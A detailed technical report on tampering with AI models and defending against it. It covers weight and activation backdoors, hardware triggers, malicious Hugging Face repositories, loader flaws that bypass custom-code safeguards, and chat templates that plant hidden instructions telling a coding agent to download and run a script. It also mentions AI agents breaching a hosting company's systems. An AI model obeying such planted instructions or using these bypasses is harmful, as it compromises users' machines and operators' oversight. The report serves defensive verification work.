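| HAMLOCK | A few model weights and the chip | The final scores | When the trigger appears |

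The "Active" column can mislead an investigator. A poisoned steering vector changes activations on every steered request, but the harm shows only when the model gets a request it would normally refuse, so in testing the vector can easily look like a backdoor with a trigger.

It is more useful to record an altered sparse autoencoder as a stored change to activations than as an attack on weights, the category for malicious adapters. A user can't merge the autoencoder into the model's own weight matrices, because it has its own non-linear step and replaces activations between layers. Its decoder does consist of learned weights, so the record can include a note that the altered file contains weights.

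HAMLOCK needs two entries, one for the weights and one for the chip. Restoring the original weights would probably disable it, because no neuron would send the signal that triggers the circuit. Restoring them may be impossible if the manufacturer has built the weights into the chip.

The restart test works for the other three attacks only if the verified copies include everything the program loads. An operator who restores the model's weights but keeps the same graph, steering vector or autoencoder will see the behaviour return and may wrongly blame the original release. If the behaviour persists after a complete restoration, running the same files and inputs on different hardware can show whether the chip is the cause.

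### How common these files are

Schulz and colleagues describe ONNX and similar computation-graph formats as common for models in production. Phone apps also often contain their own models. *MalModel* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that could target 41 per cent of the apps with on-device models, although its aim was to hide malware in the models. Research on defences has concentrated instead on theft of intellectual property. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that half of the proposed defences deal with such theft, compared with only about a quarter of the attack papers.

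Far fewer people share steering vectors, but the practice is well established among hobbyists and researchers. According to Aidakhmetov and colleagues, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, can apply a downloaded vector with one option. Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several open models, including Llama-3 and Mistral-Large. Sparse autoencoders are rarer still, because each one fits a particular model and layer. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* describes suitable ones as scarce. An operator who doesn't steer models or use autoencoders can ignore both attacks, but still has to check the graph.

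The evidence that these attacks work comes from laboratories. *ONNX-BACKDOOR*, an entry on altered graphs by the security company JFrog, mentions no incidents. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in hardware other than AI chips, including military-grade programmable chips, but acknowledge that there have been no widespread reports of attacks on AI accelerators.

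## How tampered models reach their users

Few people who download a model can judge its weights, so they rely on other signs: the account name, the download count, the file format, the program that loads the file, and the person who converted it. Each of these has proved unreliable in published cases, mostly on Hugging Face. The attackers nearly always delivered malicious programs or hidden instructions, not altered weights.

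### A familiar name and a high download count

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, researchers at HiddenLayer found an impostor under an account called Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to start the model by running a script. The script displayed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public web page using a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

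The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository (the page and files for one model), 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count is therefore poor evidence of how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository, and HiddenLayer found six more repositories under another account that contained a nearly identical script.

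Checking the account name carefully would have exposed this fake, but even a correct name can lead to the wrong model. Suppose a company's software downloads "smith-lab/summariser" each time it starts, and Smith Lab deletes its account. Somebody else can then register that account name, upload a different model called "summariser", and wait for the company's software to download it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this attack Model Namespace Reuse.

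A model that has moved to a new owner carries a similar risk. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, but SC Media explains that the redirect stops if somebody re-registers the old account and uploads a model with the same name. A company that still uses the old name may not notice the switch because its downloads never fail.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, in tests that did not target real customers. Vertex AI, a cloud service that can deploy models directly from Hugging Face, still listed a model as verified after its author's account was gone. The researchers registered the account name and uploaded a model containing a payload. SecurityWeek reports that this gave them access to the environment where Google deployed the model.

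A company can protect itself by requesting a specific commit instead of just a name. A commit is a saved version of a repository, and its identifier depends on the contents. A new owner can recreate the name, but can't put different files under the old identifier.

### Pickle and safetensors

Older model files for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, are in Python's pickle format. Pickle can save almost any Python object because it stores instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include function calls. A weight file needs only a few harmless calls, such as one that turns a block of bytes into a grid of numbers, but an attacker can add a call that starts another program. Python runs these instructions while loading the file, so the attacker's program starts before anyone prompts the model.

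Rapid7, a security company, found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake that had 108 downloads in three days before its discovery in March. The fake was a 10.2 KB pickle file, which could hold about 5,000 weights at 16 bits each, while the smallest real Qwen2 model has roughly half a billion.

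Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default lets a pickle file perform only the operations needed to load weights. Users remain at risk if they run an older version, switch the restriction off, or use a program that reads pickle files in some other way.

Safetensors avoids the problem by storing no instructions. The file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor (a grid of numbers), and the rest of the file is the numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid at 16 bits takes 33,554,432 bytes, which the loader only has to copy into memory. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) notes that the loader also rejects a file if the listed tensors don't fill it exactly, so nobody can append a program to the end.

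The safetensors format protects the computer from malicious code in a model file, but it doesn't show whether the weights are the right ones. If somebody changes a weight from −1 to 4, the file is still valid, and a backdoored model loads as safely as the original. Only a comparison with a trusted record, such as a signed checksum, would reveal the change.

The format also doesn't protect users from the other files in a repository. The fake Privacy Filter infected people through a separate script, so the format of its weights didn't matter. Even the weights can contain malware. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 project that hid a program in the low bits of the weights, where changes barely affect the model. A safetensors file could hold such a program, but another program would have to extract and start it.

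### Code that comes with the model

Some models use a design that the loading library doesn't support, so their authors supply extra Python code. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run this code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) also raise concerns about such code on other model-sharing platforms, including ModelScope and OpenCSG.

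Setting the option gives an unknown author the same power as running a program they wrote. In September and October 2026, an attacker used it to install cryptocurrency miners, which use other people's computing power to earn money. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The attacker disguised them as small test versions of Qwen2 to target people who run models on GPU servers.

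The most popular fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though Pluto Security warns that this is not the number of infected servers. The fake contained no model, and its code installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process. Some other versions gave the attacker remote control, and a later one could break out of a container (an isolated environment for running software) and take over the server. After Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

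The next campaign was much smaller. On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and access keys from the server that loaded them. The attacker had used an AI agent to build and upload the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

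The attacker had tried custom code, pickle files and a chat template designed to run commands, all in that one repository. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default, and Hugging Face's text-model library blocks the template's commands, but neither protects a user who has allowed custom code. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

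### When the loader ignores the user's choice

Users who left the option off were not always safe either. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) found that a repository could run its own code without permission through diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library gets about seven million downloads a month.

The library loaded a model in two steps. It first downloaded the files and checked whether they required custom code. It then read the downloaded files again and loaded the code they called for. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains, the check was part of the download step, not the step that loaded the code. Any code that the first step missed and the second step found would run. Three published vulnerabilities exploit this gap:

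| Vulnerability | Severity, out of 10 | How the code got past the check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | If the user requested no custom code, the second step still looked for a file called None.py, which the check ignored |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | Someone changed the configuration after the check had read it |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The code was in a different repository from the model, or the model was already on disk and the check never ran |

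The second vulnerability is the hardest to use because the attacker has only about 0.3 seconds to make the change. A repository with 10,000 new downloads a day gets one roughly every nine seconds, so a single change at a random moment would affect a download about 3 per cent of the time. The method is therefore poorly suited to attacking a particular company, but an attacker who controls a popular repository could repeat the change until someone downloads the tampered model.

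Zaban and Shani reported the first two vulnerabilities on 19 March 2026. They date the release of the corrected version, 0.38.0, to 30 April, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May. Version 0.38.0 moves the check to the point where the library loads the code. Neither account mentions attacks that used these vulnerabilities.

Hugging Face's library for text models, transformers, had a similar failure. *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that a malicious configuration file could run code even if the user had explicitly refused to allow it. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) gives the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x.

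Zaban and Shani found another problem in transformers that affects users who do read the code before allowing it. In some cases, the library fetched the newest version of the code instead of the version it had just checked. It printed a warning but still ran the new code. Requesting a specific commit prevents this too, because the author can't change that commit's code after the user has read it.

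### Converted files and chat templates

People who run language models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and chat template (a small program that formats prompts) into one file. Volunteers make many of these files by converting other people's models, so a user may have to trust the original developer, a second person who modified the model and a third who converted it.

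Düzgün, who publishes through a project called Malspark, scanned Hugging Face's public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of them, both "uncensored" models, which had 1,488 and 458 downloads according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). The name of the more popular one suggests that it was a conversion of a model from which another uploader had already removed the refusals.

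Each file had a Windows trojan after the last tensor. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts listed in the header, so they ignored the trojan and the models worked normally. In one file, the attacker had also compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for.

The trojan needed something to start it, so on 26 November Mir2k changed both chat templates to tell the model to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran that command, it extracted the trojan from the model file. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that chatting with the model alone did not infect anyone. Once started, the trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

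The figure of 2,428 downloads overstates the damage, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the instruction to run it. Adding the instruction later may have helped the attacker, because someone who inspected the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong.

The account timdedid uploaded the other three models, which had 482 downloads. When a user's message included a common phrase for starting a question, their templates added a false system instruction telling a coding agent to download and run a script. The templates themselves contained no program. This method could be more dangerous than the Mir2k method because an agent with permission to run commands might obey without the user copying anything. Nobody has established what the script did.

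The timdedid models had a trigger, like the backdoors that researchers have trained into weights, but anyone who opened the template could read both the trigger and the instruction. The attack does not depend on GGUF. Düzgün points out that models in safetensors or pickle format usually have the same kind of template in a separate file. He also notes that researchers had demonstrated hidden instructions in templates before, including on 18 models in a 2026 study, but only in the laboratory.

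Attackers can also replace a model while it is being deployed. Unit 42 studied Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI, which first put a customer's model in a storage area with a predictable name. Because these names are unique across Google Cloud, an attacker who registered the name first could swap the model before Google's service loaded it. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-2473* reports that the attacker needed only the customer's project ID, and that the researchers used a pickle file to run code on the customer's model server. An attacker could have sent altered weights by the same route, and comparing the customer's own copy with its checksum would not have revealed the swap.

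### Whether the July 2026 intrusion altered any hosted model

Anyone with write access to Hugging Face's storage could alter many models without taking over any user's account. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the company's internal systems. There is no public evidence that they altered a hosted model.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). The company also verified that its published software packages and container images were clean, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). Hugging Face later reported no unauthorised changes to its software and no database writes from the machines it examined.

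*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruders had no write access. Hugging Face has not published a comparison of every hosted model with an earlier copy. Someone who recorded a model's checksum before July can check whether that model has changed by downloading it again and comparing checksums.

### Where the cases belong in the grid

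None of the real attacks in 2026 fits any of the four cells, because none of the reports describes a change to a model's weights or to the way it computes activations:

| Attack | What delivered it | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | A script that the user ran | None reported |
| Fake Qwen2, March | A pickle file | There was no model |
| Fake Qwen2 models, September and October | Custom code | The most popular had no model |
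| JFrog's credential stealer, November | Custom code, pickle files and a template | There was no working model |
| Mir2k, November | A template and a trojan in the model file | A hidden instruction in every request |
| timdedid, November | A template | A hidden instruction after a trigger |

The two template attacks are persistent but fall outside the grid, like other changes to a prompt template. The other four are ordinary malware stored in a model repository. For these, the restart test can cause more harm, because reloading the stored files runs the malware again. An operator who suspects such an attack should isolate the machine before testing anything.

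Name reuse and the loader vulnerabilities have no fixed place in the grid because they are ways of delivering an attack. Somebody who took over an abandoned name could upload backdoored weights, a persistent change to weights. Code that runs during loading could add a steering vector to the activations. In the published demonstrations, researchers only ran commands on the victim's machine.

Some malware reports that mention Hugging Face involve no model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an attacker who used the site only to store malware and stolen data. PoisonGPT had altered weights, but it was a demonstration.

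### Are weight backdoors rare, or do scanners miss them?

The lack of known cases could mean that attackers seldom upload backdoored weights. It could also mean that they do and nobody has noticed.

The scans provide almost no evidence either way. Düzgün's scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of them contained GGUF files. Five of these, or about one in 45,000, were malicious. Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model. It can also produce a cleaned copy of a file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them would remain.

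Hugging Face's automatic scanners have a similar gap. Antipov reports that the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog checked the fake Qwen2 models for known malware and dangerous file formats, but missed the malicious Python code. If they can miss a cryptocurrency miner in readable code, a clean scan is very little evidence that a model's billions of weights are safe.

Suppose there are N backdoored models on the site, and a scan has a chance d of detecting each one. The chance that it finds none is:

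$$P(\text{none found}) = (1-d)^N$$

If a scan doesn't examine how the weights behave, its chance of detecting each backdoored model (d) is zero, so it will find nothing whether the number of backdoored models (N) is zero or 10,000. Even if d were 1 per cent, the scan would miss all of 100 backdoored models about 37 per cent of the time.

Banerjee and Aarne give the better argument that weight backdoors are rare, which is that ordinary criminals earn more from theft. The 2026 cases support this, since a fake repository with no weights got thousands of downloads.

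But the known cases are also the easiest to discover. Malicious code has to run on someone's machine, where it may leave files, processes and network connections. Pluto Security found the first wave of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account, and the attacker in JFrog's case published their own keys. A backdoor in the weights leaves far fewer clues, since the only sign may be an odd answer to one unusual prompt.

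Weight backdoors are therefore probably rare among criminals who want quick money. That argument doesn't apply to a patient attacker, such as an intelligence service, with a particular target. Researchers would learn more by testing the behaviour of a random sample of popular fine-tuned models than by scanning file formats again, which would not help to find a backdoor in the weights. They would still have to guess what might trigger the backdoor.

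## Checking that the running model is the released one

An operator can confirm that a server is running the model its developer released by making six checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious:

1. Obtain the model's checksum from a source that an attacker could not have changed.
2. Verify the developer's signature.
3. Compare every file the server will load with the signed list.
4. Load the model on an isolated machine.
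5. Establish which software is serving the model.
6. Compare its outputs with those of a reference copy.

These checks compare the model with a trusted original, so they can find only changes made after the release. An operator without a clean original has to search the model itself for a backdoor.

### Where the checksum comes from

Publishers commonly compute checksums with SHA-256, a hash function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. At 2 GB a second, hashing the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 70 seconds.

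As Tanveer points out, a checksum that arrives with a malicious model doesn't show that the model is harmless. Whoever replaced the file could also have replaced the checksum beside it. The operator should use a checksum from the developer's own site, or one recorded before the suspected attack.

### How model signing works

A signature lets the operator accept a checksum from any source, provided they know who should have signed it. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for these signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how the format works.

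The publisher's program hashes each file in the model's folder and writes a manifest M, which lists the files with their hashes. It then signs the manifest with a private key:

$$M=\big\{(\text{name}_1,H(\text{file}_1)),\dots,(\text{name}_n,H(\text{file}_n))\big\},\qquad s=\text{Sign}(\text{private key},M)$$

H is the hash function and s is the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce s, but anyone with the matching public key can check that s belongs to M. The program saves M and s in a separate file without changing the model's files.

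Signing one manifest for the whole folder is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the current weights with an older tokenizer, and both would pass. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition for AI security, adds that a program can hash the files in parallel and split very large ones into pieces. Hashing the manifest itself gives a single "root hash" that identifies the entire model.

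To verify the model, the operator first decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the manifest. If an attacker has changed a weight, the hash of that file no longer matches. If the attacker has also updated the manifest to match, the signature is no longer valid. The attacker can sign the new manifest, but only under a different identity.

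A model can therefore have a valid signature from the wrong signer. The uploader of the fake Privacy Filter, for example, could have validly signed it as Open-OSS. This is why the command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to name the expected signer and the login service that confirms the signer's identity. Sigstore is a signing system that issues short-lived certificates tied to a login, so the publisher has no long-term key to steal. However, someone who takes over the publisher's login can still sign models as the publisher.

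CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hosting site altering a model is true only for users who verify the signature and know who should have signed it. A valid signature also doesn't show that the version is current, so a site could still offer an old release with a known fault.

Adoption of OMS signing is limited. According to CoSAI, every model that NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it. There seems to be no public count of signed models on other sites. If a model is unsigned, an operator can record its hashes at the first download and use them to detect later changes, but this won't detect changes made before the download.

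### What the signer cannot vouch for

A valid signature shows who signed the model and that its bytes haven't changed since. Like a valid checksum, it doesn't show that the training was clean.

If the developer signs the weights only at publication, an insider could alter them after training, and the developer would then sign the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing the weights as soon as training ends and again at publication.

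A signed statement can also describe how the developer made the model and what data they used. The signature proves who made the statement, but the statement may be wrong. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating such records as proof that a system is safe. Even an honest list of training datasets could include a poisoned one.

### Every file the server loads

The manifest protects only the files it lists, and the weights are just one of them:

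| File | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Computation graph | Add an operation that alters activations |
| Tokenizer | Make the model read different words |
| Prompt template | Insert hidden instructions into every request |
| Adapter | Change the weights the model uses |
| Steering vector or sparse autoencoder | Push activations in a new direction |
| Custom code or server plugin | Any of these |

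It is easy to check a model's weights and overlook its tokenizer. Suppose the tokenizer turns "allow" into token 512 and "deny" into token 873. If somebody swaps the two numbers, the model receives the token for "allow" wherever the operator wrote "deny", even though its weights are correct. ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers* therefore recommends signing the entire model, so that verification fails if anyone has changed a file.

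Schulz and colleagues propose hashing the graph's full definition, including the order of its operations. They also propose a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases, and automatic comparisons each time a company redeploys a model. A mismatch needs investigation to establish whether it came from an attack, because legitimate software also rewrites graphs. They cite tests in which a tool for optimising ONNX graphs changed the accuracy of nearly 30 per cent of the image-classification networks.

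The operator also has to check the server for files that aren't in the manifest, such as an extra adapter or plugin.

### Conversion, merging and build records

The developer's signature no longer applies once somebody quantizes, merges or fine-tunes a model, because the new file has a different hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem for quantized models. CoSAI asks whoever makes the new file to sign it. That signature identifies who made the file, but it doesn't show that the file came from the original model.

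A signed build record is meant to supply the connection. For a quantized model, it should contain:

- the hash of the source model
- the conversion program, its version and its settings
- any sample text the program used to choose the rounding
- the hash of the result

SLSA, a set of guidelines for software supply chains, already defines a record that can hold this information. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* argues that quantization needs stricter rules that specifically require these details. It cites studies of Hugging Face that describe missing provenance as a general problem for people who reuse models.

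If the conversion program always produces the same bytes from the same input, anybody can repeat the conversion from the record and compare hashes. The same works for a merge if the record lists every source model and its share. Fine-tuning is harder to check this way because different hardware rounds differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) repeated training in blocks of steps and found small differences in the weights, which grew with the length of the block. A verifier has to allow for such differences, so it could miss a small enough edit.

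Models often go through several conversions. *Atlas* (2025), a provenance framework unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, records each step and includes each record's hash in the next record. Changing an early record would then break every later link.

Even a complete and truthful record can't stop a backdoor that appears only after quantization, because repeating the honest conversion reproduces it exactly.

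### Loading the model in isolation

CoSAI recommends verifying the files again immediately before loading them. The diffusers library, for example, was vulnerable because it checked a repository and then read it again before running its code, so the code could change between the two reads. The operator can avoid this problem by copying the verified files to read-only storage and loading only that copy.

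The first load should take place on a machine with no network connection, passwords or access keys. Malware in the model's files would then have little to steal and no way to send it out. Attempts to open a connection or start another program are good reasons to reject the model, but their absence is not evidence that the weights are unaltered.

### Hardware attestation

An intruder can run perfectly genuine files on altered serving software. Remote attestation uses the hardware to report which software a machine has started. Before each component runs, the machine hashes it and adds the result to a running measurement m:

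$$m_k = H\big(m_{k-1}\,\|\,H(\text{component}_k)\big)$$

The symbol ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing any component, or the order in which the components start, changes the final measurement. A protected part of the chip signs this measurement with a key that ordinary software can't read. The reply must also include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that an intruder can't resend an old reply. The verifier then compares the measurement with a list of approved values.

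The result covers only what the machine measured. If the measurement includes the serving program but not the weights or a plugin, those can change without affecting the result. Schulz and colleagues note that InferONNX, a system that runs models inside a protected area of a processor, assumes that the incoming file is authentic. It would therefore give a backdoored graph the same protection as a clean one.

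Attestation at startup also misses later changes. If Rowhammer flips a bit in a weight an hour after startup, the signed measurement stays the same. It would also miss an attack like GPUBreach, which altered a mathematics library that was already in GPU memory.

Another approach is to have the protected hardware check the GPU's work as it runs. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes VeriAttn, a system that does this for attention. The paper sets the permitted error using clean GPU results, then tests the system by changing entries by 1 per cent, or by 0.01 where the entry is smaller than 1. These tests don't show whether VeriAttn would detect much smaller changes.

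### Recomputing the outputs

The remaining check is to give a trusted copy the same prompts and compare the answers. They won't always match, even if nobody has altered anything, because computers round as they add, so the order of additions affects the result. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. The order can depend on the GPU and on how many requests the server is processing together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times gave 80 different answers, although it always chose the most likely token.

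Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to distinguish this noise from a real change. A model normally chooses each token partly at random. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they also get the same random numbers, and each possible token i has the score:

$$z_i=\ell_i+T\,g_i$$

Here ℓ is the model's own score for the token, g is the random number and T is the temperature, which sets how much randomness to allow. The provider should choose the token with the highest z. The verifier computes z on the trusted copy and measures how far the provider's token falls short of the highest:

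$$d=\max_i z_i - z_{\text{chosen}}$$

Take three possible tokens at a temperature of 1:

| Token | ℓ | g | z | d if the provider chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Paris | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Rome | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Rounding could easily explain the choice of Paris, but the choice of Rome would be suspicious. In practice over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly, so the verifier limits the effect of extreme values and averages d over many tokens. It can process a finished answer in one pass, which takes less compute than generating it again.

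The researchers tested this on three models, deliberately misconfiguring the server in several ways. The hardest was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The scores below measure how well d separated altered from honest outputs when false alarms could not exceed 1 per cent. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect:

| Change to the server | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
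|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV cache at 8 bits instead of 16 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's abstract gives a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens, but without a limit on false alarms. That limit matters because an operator who checks 1,000 honest batches a day at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate will get about ten false alarms a day. It therefore makes sense to check a larger sample after an alarm.

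The temperature change went undetected because the researchers had accepted outputs from several kinds of GPU setup as honest, which widened the range of normal results. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. The numerical format also affects how much results vary between runs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that 32-bit arithmetic reduced the difference between two runs by three to four orders of magnitude compared with BF16.

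Comparing activations needs far fewer tokens. The provider sends a compressed version of its activations with each answer, and the verifier compares them with activations it computes itself. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this separated 4-bit from 16-bit weights perfectly with four tokens, and the score for the 8-bit cache reached 0.998 with 16 tokens. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that matching activations show only that a text is consistent with the model. A dishonest provider could produce the text some other way and compute the activations afterwards.

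### Checking a service from outside

Karvonen and colleagues also tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each in November 2025. Two matched their advertised settings well. The other three differed more from the reference, two of them probably because they used an older prompt template. A difference in outputs therefore doesn't identify its cause, which the operator still has to find.

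This method needs the weights, so customers can't use it for closed models. The provider could in principle supply a mathematical proof of each computation, but proofs remain extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, reduce the computation needed by checking a small share of requests, and report that this lowers the provider's output by less than 1 per cent. They designed it to catch providers who substitute a cheaper model to save money or who overcharge for tokens.

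### Small changes and rare triggers

A provider cutting costs alters many answers, whereas an intruder may alter only those sent to a single customer. If a verifier checks a random 1 per cent of all requests and ten requests received altered answers, it misses all ten about 90 per cent of the time. With 300 altered answers, the chance of missing them all falls to about 5 per cent. These figures assume that the verifier recognises every altered answer it checks.

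Averaging makes bugs that affect few tokens harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1 per cent of the time. The average d did not reveal it in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest outputs came from several hardware setups. A second version that counted only the most extreme values detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. It is worth calculating both, since the second adds almost no computation.

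Direct edits to weights can have even smaller effects. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 changed the model's next-token probabilities on eight ordinary prompts by 0.000015, on a scale where identical predictions score zero. Two copies of GPT-2 that he fine-tuned identically except for the random seed differed by 0.057, about 3,800 times as much. Phi-2 and GPT-2 are different models, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but comparing predictions on prompts without the trigger would very probably have missed the edit.

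If the developer released the model with a backdoor, comparing the running model's answers with those of a reference copy can't reveal it, even when the input contains the trigger, because both copies have the same backdoor and give the same answer.

### A worked investigation

Suppose a company runs an open model to help its staff choose suppliers, and staff notice that it often recommends one little-known firm. The operator collects 500 saved requests and finds the firm in 40 of the answers.

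A mismatch could be an accident. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's serving system that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The operator therefore doesn't assume an attack, but still copies the server's memory, logs and KV cache before changing anything. The operator also records the exact prompts, random seeds and settings.

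The model's files all match the developer's signed manifest. The operator clears the cache, restarts the server from verified copies and repeats the 500 requests. The firm appears in 38 answers, so the cause is probably not a runtime change.

Next, the operator loads the same files on a reference machine with the same type of GPU and a clean installation of the serving software without plugins. The firm appears in none of the 500 answers. So, at least for these requests, the cause must be something on the first server and not the released model. If the reference machine had also recommended the firm, the operator would have had to suspect the release or something in the saved prompts.

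Both machines convert the prompts into the same tokens, which rules out the tokenizer and the template. The operator then compares activations layer by layer and finds that they match up to layer 15, apart from rounding, and differ clearly from layer 16 onwards. The server loads no adapters, but a plugin for measuring speed reads the activations at layer 16. The firm disappears from the answers when the operator turns the plugin off and returns when the operator turns it back on.

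The operator can now classify the attack as a persistent change to activations. The plugin, which the server loads at every start, makes the change in the residual stream at layer 16. The attack seems to have a trigger, since only some requests produce the recommendation. The plugin's code should show what the trigger is. The attacker needed access to the plugin or its supplier, but not to the model's files.

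The operator removes the plugin, reports it to the supplier and checks every other machine that uses it. The plugin's code could have changed other things on the server, so rebuilding the machine is safer than deleting one file.

### Which check finds which attack

In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) match defences to the stage of an attack. They recommend cleaning the data to guard against poisoned training, and using provenance records and hardware protection to guard against altered weights. They also describe attacks that combine two stages, including one in which the attacker prepares a model that appears harmless until a single bit flips in memory and activates its backdoor. If the publisher is the attacker, the file passes every signature check, and only a check of the running system can catch the flip.

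The table covers changes made after the release:

| Check | Weights, persistent | Weights, runtime | Activations, persistent | Activations, runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Finds any change to a listed file | No | Finds changes to a listed graph, vector or plugin | No |
| Build record, with the conversion repeated | Finds edits made during or after conversion | No | Finds changes to a converted graph | No |
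| Attestation at startup | Only if it measures the weights | No | Only if it measures the altered file | No |
| Repeated checksums of weights in memory | Only if the first checksum came from a clean copy | Finds changes still present at the time of the check | No | No |
| Recomputed outputs | Finds frequent or large effects | Finds frequent or large effects | Finds frequent or large effects | Finds frequent or large effects |

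## Searching a model for a hidden backdoor

If the released model may contain a backdoor, or nobody has a clean copy for comparison, an investigator has to search the model itself. Each method of doing this depends on something the attacker may not have done:

| Method | What the investigator needs | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | The model's answers | A test prompt contains the trigger |
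| Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation | The weights | The trigger is short and its effect is measurable |
| Recovering memorised text | The weights | The model memorised the poisoned examples |
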